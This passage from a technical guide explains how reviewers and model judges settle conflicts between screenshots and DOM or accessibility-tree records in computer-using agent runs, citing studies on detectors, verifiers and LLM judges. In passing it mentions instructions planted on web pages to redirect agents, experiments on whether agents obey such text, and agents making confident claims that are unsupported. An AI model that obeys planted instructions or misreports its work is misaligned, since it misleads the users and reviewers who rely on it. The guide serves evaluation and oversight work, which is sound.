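Only 45 of the 543 alerts are real, or about one in twelve. In general, if *p* is the share of steps with a real conflict, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

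For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only five real alerts.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per step is already hard to reach, because the reader can misread any of the many elements on a screen. Xu and Wang's screenshots had about 38 elements each. If errors were independent, the reader could misread only about one element in 740 for 95% of screens to be read without error. At the 1.6% error rate of their specially trained model, about 45% of screens would contain at least one error. Misreadings cluster on the same elements, so the real share would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

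The most effective way to reduce false alarms is to compare fewer parts of the page. Someone reviewing purchases may need only the total, the item, the delivery date and the name of the button the agent pressed. Four comparisons per step produce far fewer false alarms than 38, but the program will then miss an instruction planted elsewhere on the page.

The cause tests can remove many of the remaining false alarms. If they kept 95% of the real alerts and cleared 90% of the false ones (again, invented rates), about 43 of the remaining 93 alerts would be real. Grouping alerts also helps because misreadings recur, so hundreds of alerts may come from a few awkward elements that a person can check once. Permanently silencing alerts from those elements would be risky, because a real conflict could later appear in one of them.

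The five missed conflicts are harder to find because they are spread among 9,457 unflagged steps. A random sample of 200 of those steps would include at least one only about 10% of the time. To estimate the detector's miss rate, a team will learn more by planting known conflicts, some as small as a single changed digit, in copies of saved pages and counting how many the detector misses.

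## How a reviewer settles a conflict

After software sorts the alerts, a person still has to decide what the remaining ones mean. People who build and test agents settle conflicts by trusting the screenshot, trusting the DOM record, or choosing a record based on the question they need to answer. Either of the first two can be a sensible default for a benchmark. The third works better for a dispute about a single step, because "which total is right?" usually combines several questions with different answers.

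### Trusting the pixels

The main argument for trusting the screenshot is that people act on what the display shows. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across desktop, mobile and web applications, captures the whole screen at every step to match what a person sees. It also uses screenshots because every platform can produce them, while not every application exposes clean structured data.

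The WebRetriever Challenge made this preference a rule. Its organisers approved a tool that scrolls to a given word on the page, provided the agent still reads its answer from the screenshot. Han let his agent use DOM text to verify a value it had already read, but not to replace it. Such rules make an agent bring its evidence onto the screen, where others can check it. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as data interfaces and search engines.

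Structured records also contain many elements that don't appear on screen. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* cites a human re-annotation of the Rico app screens in which 10.6% of the nodes had no valid visual counterpart and 37.4% of the screens had at least one such node. The paper defines the correct answer as whatever the pixels show. In its test, two people given a screenshot and a conflicting structure followed the structure only 3% of the time. But the questions were about the visible state of the interface, so this result doesn't show that the screenshot is the better record for other questions.

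Trusting the screenshot works badly when the image is poor. In the same study, models fell to roughly chance accuracy (54% and 59%) when the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screen, and a correct structure restored accuracy to 95% and 100%. A screenshot also can't show what a screen-reader user heard or whether the shop's server accepted an order.

### Trusting the structure

Korgul and colleagues make the clearest case for the structured record. They gave the agents in their main experiments only accessibility trees, partly because the same page state always produces the same text, which lets other researchers repeat the test. A planted instruction also reaches the agent exactly as the researchers wrote it, so there is no doubt about whether the model could read it in an image. Trees are also cheaper than images and work with text-only models.

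The DOM record's exactness also helps reviewers, who may disagree about whether a small digit in a screenshot is a 3 or an 8, but not about whether a file contains the characters "$41". However, the DOM record is evidence of what the agent received only if the agent takes the DOM tree as input.

An exact copy can also mislead a reviewer about what a user could do. Vardanyan notes that on many commercial sites whose developers haven't done the extra accessibility work, the accessibility tree hides important interactions or lists them in an order that is hard for models to interpret. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking task in which a privacy dialog covered the form. The agent that read the tree didn't recognise that the dialog blocked the page and tried to use the form, while the agent that worked from screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. Both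 failed, and a reviewer with only the tree could easily have missed that the dialog blocked the form.

### Letting the question decide

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks whether a computer-using agent has finished its task. They point out that different sources provide evidence of different things. An action log records that the agent tried to edit a document, a screenshot can show the edited text, and reading the file shows whether the edit was saved.

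Their software also separates *attested* evidence, which is an observation of the system's state, from *asserted* evidence, which is a record of what the agent intended or claimed. A screenshot taken after an action is attested evidence of its result. The agent's report that the action succeeded is asserted evidence, which can suggest where to look but can't establish the result by itself. By this rule, the agent's answer of $41 doesn't count as independent confirmation of the $41 in the DOM record.

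Reviewers who choose a record for each question can favour the one that supports what they already believe. A fixed rule such as "the screenshot wins" avoids this weakness, but reviewers can also guard against it by writing down the question, and which record would answer it, before they look at the figures. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with models in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the run in a single call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done, so they now have the model write the criteria from the task alone.

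The first two policies are less opposed than they look. The WebRetriever organisers chose a record suited to testing whether an agent could find an answer by operating a site, and Korgul and colleagues chose one suited to testing whether agents obey text they have received.

### The procedure

1. **State the question.** "Did the agent misreport the total it received?" and "Would the user have seen $85?" need separate findings. The second also needs a stated viewer.
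2. **Confirm that both records show the same moment and frame.** Compare the timestamps, scroll position, scale and embedded frame, and use a second DOM record if the recorder bracketed the screenshot. The researchers behind *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) kept a page representation and screenshots from before and after every action, which makes this step much easier.
3. **Locate the element.** Find what the DOM record has at the position of the $85, then find every occurrence of $41 and $85 in the record. Two figures in two different elements may not contradict each other at all.
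4. **Name the cause.** Say whether the page hid the text, moved it, drew it with an unusual font or painted it on a canvas, or whether the recorder created the difference. Note the test that supports this explanation. If no test does, write "cause unknown" and carry on.
5. **Choose the record that answers the question.** The table below gives defaults.
6. **Seek a third source.** This could be a network response, an order confirmation or the state of the server.
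7. **Ask whether the difference would have changed the action.** If the user's limit was $100, both totals allowed the purchase. If it was $50, only one did. Where it matters which figure the agent relied on, rerun the step from the saved agent input.
8. **Write the finding.** Answer each question separately, and use "undetermined" where the evidence doesn't settle it.

| Question | Preferred record | Fallback | Main way it fails |
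|---|---|---|---|
| What did the page store? | DOM record | Server's HTML and later responses | The copy comes from another moment or lacks a frame |
| What did the display show? | Original screenshot | Page redrawn with its own fonts and images | The capture omits a menu, or the reader misreads a digit |
| What did the agent receive? | Saved agent input | Input rebuilt with the agent's own software | The rebuilt input is fuller or sharper than the real one |
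| What would a sighted user have noticed? | Screenshot, described by someone who hasn't heard about the dispute | Measurements of size and contrast | Knowing where to look makes faint text seem obvious |
| What would a screen-reader user have heard? | Accessibility tree | The live page with a screen reader | The page changed without an announcement |
| Which control did the agent press? | Log of the element that received the click | Click position on a correctly scaled screenshot | A transparent element covers the visible one |
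| What did the shop charge? | Payment or order record | Order confirmation | The charge includes a later change |

VeriCUA's results show why "undetermined" needs to be a separate verdict. The software marks a requirement as met only with attested support, as unmet only when separate checks refute it, and otherwise as undetermined. In tests on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it reached a definite verdict on 82% of runs and was right on 95.1% of those. A model that judged every run from the observations it was given was right on 78.4%.

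When Sun and colleagues counted every undecided run as a failure, VeriCUA's accuracy across all AndroidWorld runs was 90.5%. Their figures imply that about 30% of the undecided runs had succeeded. The same calculation gives slightly over half for OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A reviewer who treats missing evidence as proof of a mistake would therefore wrongly blame many agents.

### Third sources

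The screenshot and the DOM record come from the same browser page, so neither can establish what happened outside it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the decisive evidence may be in files, databases or live web content that the judge never received, in which case the verdict rests on the judge's prior beliefs. *ProRe* (2025) gives an example in which the agent saw only part of some event names and answered incorrectly. The recorded run lacked the information needed to judge the answer.

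For web pages, network traffic is often the most useful third source. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), WebArena Verified, a corrected version of a widely used web benchmark, checks some tasks by whether the browser sent a particular request. But a request shows only what the browser asked for, so the reviewer needs the response and its arrival time to find out what total the shop's server supplied.

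An order confirmation for $85 is good evidence of what the shop charged, but weak evidence of what the page displayed before the agent pressed "Pay", because the shop might have added the postage afterwards. The reviewer therefore also needs to match each third source to the question it can answer.

Reopening the page is usually a poor way to settle a conflict. Of the 100 public WebRetriever tasks that Han examined, 13 had reference answers that no longer matched the live site or used a different definition of the quantity. He recommends storing a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having its judge use only screenshots captured during the run.

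They also distinguish a correct answer from a supported one. In one example, an agent confidently reported what the health site WebMD says about burnout, but it had reached only a page of loosely related search results, and the statement never appeared on the screen. Even if WebMD does say this somewhere, the agent hadn't verified it. However, their test counts only screenshots as observed evidence, so for an agent that reads text, it would treat $41 on the remapped-font page as unsupported even though the agent had received it.

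VeriCUA's tests suggest that a reviewer wrongly passes fewer failed runs when it can check evidence beyond the recorded run. VeriCUA could inspect the machine's files and databases as well as the screen, and it wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, compared with 15.4% for the model that judged only the observations it was given. On OSWorld, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. The two methods differ in other ways, so the extra sources may not account for the whole improvement.

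### The $85 and $41 case, resolved three times

Suppose the agent reads only the accessibility tree, the recorder saved that input, and the user asked for the total. A reviewer can use Rosset and colleagues' distinction between process and outcome here. The process score measures how well the agent worked in the circumstances, and the outcome is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure.

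On a page with a remapped font, the agent's saved input contains a single total, $41, while the screenshot and the order confirmation show $85. A test drawing of the digits confirms that the font explains the difference. Both records are accurate, and the agent reported its input correctly. More careful reading of the same text wouldn't have helped, so the process was sound although the outcome failed. The fault lies with the page and with whoever decided that the agent needed only text. If the agent had also received the screenshot, the reviewer would judge it more harshly, because it would have had both figures and should have mentioned the mismatch.

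In the case of a late price update, a second DOM record contains $85, and the network log shows that the postage arrived after the agent read the page but before the recorder took its screenshot. The $41 the agent read was therefore correct at the time. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what else was in its input. If the page said "Calculating postage", the agent should have waited. If nothing suggested that the total was provisional, the agent made no obvious mistake in its answer. Pressing "Pay" several seconds later without checking the total again would be a more serious failure, at least in a shop where prices can change.

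*A hidden duplicate element.* The DOM record contains both figures. The visible summary has "Total to pay: $85", and an off-screen element has "Goods: $41". The reviewer's first search had stopped at $41. The tree includes off-screen text, so the agent received both lines and could have chosen correctly from the labels. The agent misread them, although its builder could have made the error less likely by filtering out off-screen text. If both lines had said "Total", the agent should have reported the ambiguity, and more of the blame would fall on the page and the filtering. If the page had hidden the $41 with `display: none`, the agent would normally have received only $85 from the page, and its answer would need another explanation.

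The user received the wrong total in all three cases, but the agent's share of the blame ranges from none to most. The screenshot, the first DOM record and the answer are the same each time, so a reviewer could not have distinguished the cases using any rule about which record to trust.

Without the saved input, part of the finding has to stay open. For the late update, a reviewer might write:

The page stored a total of $41 at 0 ms. The total changed when the postage arrived at 100 ms. The display showed $85 at 180 ms, and the page stored $85 at 200 ms. Nobody saved the agent's input, so a reviewer can't determine whether it received $41 or $85. The agent's answer was $44 below the amount charged.

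### When the reviewer is a model

Teams often give this work to a language model because people can't read thousands of runs. Two studies measured how a model's judgments change when it receives a screenshot, a structured tree or both.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared judges' verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 web-agent runs. It reported precision, the share of runs passed by the judge that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) made the same comparison on 931 Android app runs and reported accuracy. Its judges received three screenshots from each run, while those in *AgentRewardBench* received only the final state of the page.

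| Input besides the task and actions | Web: precision (GPT-4o mini) | Web: recall (GPT-4o mini) | Apps: accuracy (GPT-5-mini) | Apps: accuracy (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | – | – |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | – | – |
| Screenshots | 64.5% | 78.3% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

Adding the tree to the screenshots made little difference in either study. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracts the judge, but the effect on precision is small and comes from one small model. GPT-4o, a larger model, had slightly higher precision with the tree (69.8%) than with the screenshot (68.1%).

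The app study may also understate the value of trees. Its human annotators worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, so the reference labels would rarely reflect a fact that appeared only in the tree. By contrast, Lù and colleagues' annotators could check the trees and the sites when the screenshots weren't enough.

How a judge receives the images seems to matter more than whether it also gets a tree. Nam and colleagues had a model first extract the visible evidence from the screenshots and then judge the run from those notes. Its agreement with people was 89% to 97%, compared with 58% to 72% when it judged the raw images. The notes can lose details. In one case, a product photo supported an answer, but the notes left out what the photo showed.

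Judges also tend to accept the agent's claims. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent opened the wrong product and wrote that it was the item in the second row and second column, and a judge without the screenshot accepted this. The judge in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) avoids some of this because it isn't given the agent's final response, but it therefore can't check the answer "$41". Rosset and colleagues score each run with and without the screenshots to expose unsupported claims, and trust the screenshots over the agent when the two conflict. On the remapped-font page, that rule would probably make an accurate report of the agent's input look like a fabrication.

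*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes NavEval, which adds network traffic to the evidence. NavEval receives the task, the site's address, the agent's actions, the final screenshot and the requests that the browser sent. Software keeps only requests to the relevant site and removes random or irrelevant fields, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether the agent succeeded. The requests can show exactly which search terms and filters the agent applied, which may not be visible in the screenshot.

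NavEval agreed with human experts 91.2% of the time, against 55.5% to 81.0% for four other methods. The method that scored 81.0% used the same Claude model as NavEval, so the model alone doesn't explain the lead. On a second benchmark, NavEval's agreement was 97.0%. These figures look less impressive given how often the agents failed. People passed only about 21% of runs on the basic navigation tasks, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them about 79% of the time.

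NavEval also wouldn't settle the checkout case, because it receives the browser's requests and the total would be in the server's response. It checks whether an agent navigated correctly, and Dong and colleagues relied on people to check the answers in their end-to-end tasks.

None of these studies tested judges on runs chosen because the two records conflicted. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* comes closest, but it tested what models believe about a screen, not how they judge a finished run. It changed a piece of text in the structure but not in the screenshot, and seven models followed the altered structure in 41% to 79% of cases. All seven could read the text well from the screenshot alone.

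The results on unedited pages are more worrying for a reviewer. When a clock, counter or price ticker had changed between the DOM capture and the screenshot, four open models gave the outdated value from the DOM in 38% to 88% of cases. The sample was only 42 cases from 11 sites, but these cases closely resemble the late price update. A model reviewer that receives both records might therefore report $41 as the displayed total even though it can read the $85 in the screenshot.

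Instructions can change which record a model follows. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, the share of correctly perceived cases in which it followed the structure fell from 51% to 5%. But this instruction imposes the trust-pixels policy, which gives the wrong answer when the question is what a text-only agent received. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) uses a more flexible prompt, which tells the model to trust a visual reading if its confidence is above 7 out of 10 and to fall back on the text if it is below 4. The prompt doesn't specify what to do from 4 to 7, where "undetermined" would be a natural answer. Because it relies on the model's confidence in its own reading, a confident misreading would still be accepted.

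*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that whether models favoured an image or a conflicting text depended on the model and on which came first. So a team can run the judge with the screenshot and the DOM record in both orders, and have a person review any case where the verdict changes.

Giving a model the steps of the procedure separately is safer. One call reads the crop of the screenshot without receiving the DOM text. Ordinary code then compares the result with the stored characters, and another call answers a single stated question from the record chosen for it. A team can test this arrangement on the three versions of the checkout case, with the cause and the agent's input known in advance. The agent is at fault for answering $41 in the hidden-duplicate version but not in the remapped-font version, so a judge that always blames it or always excuses it will fail one of them.
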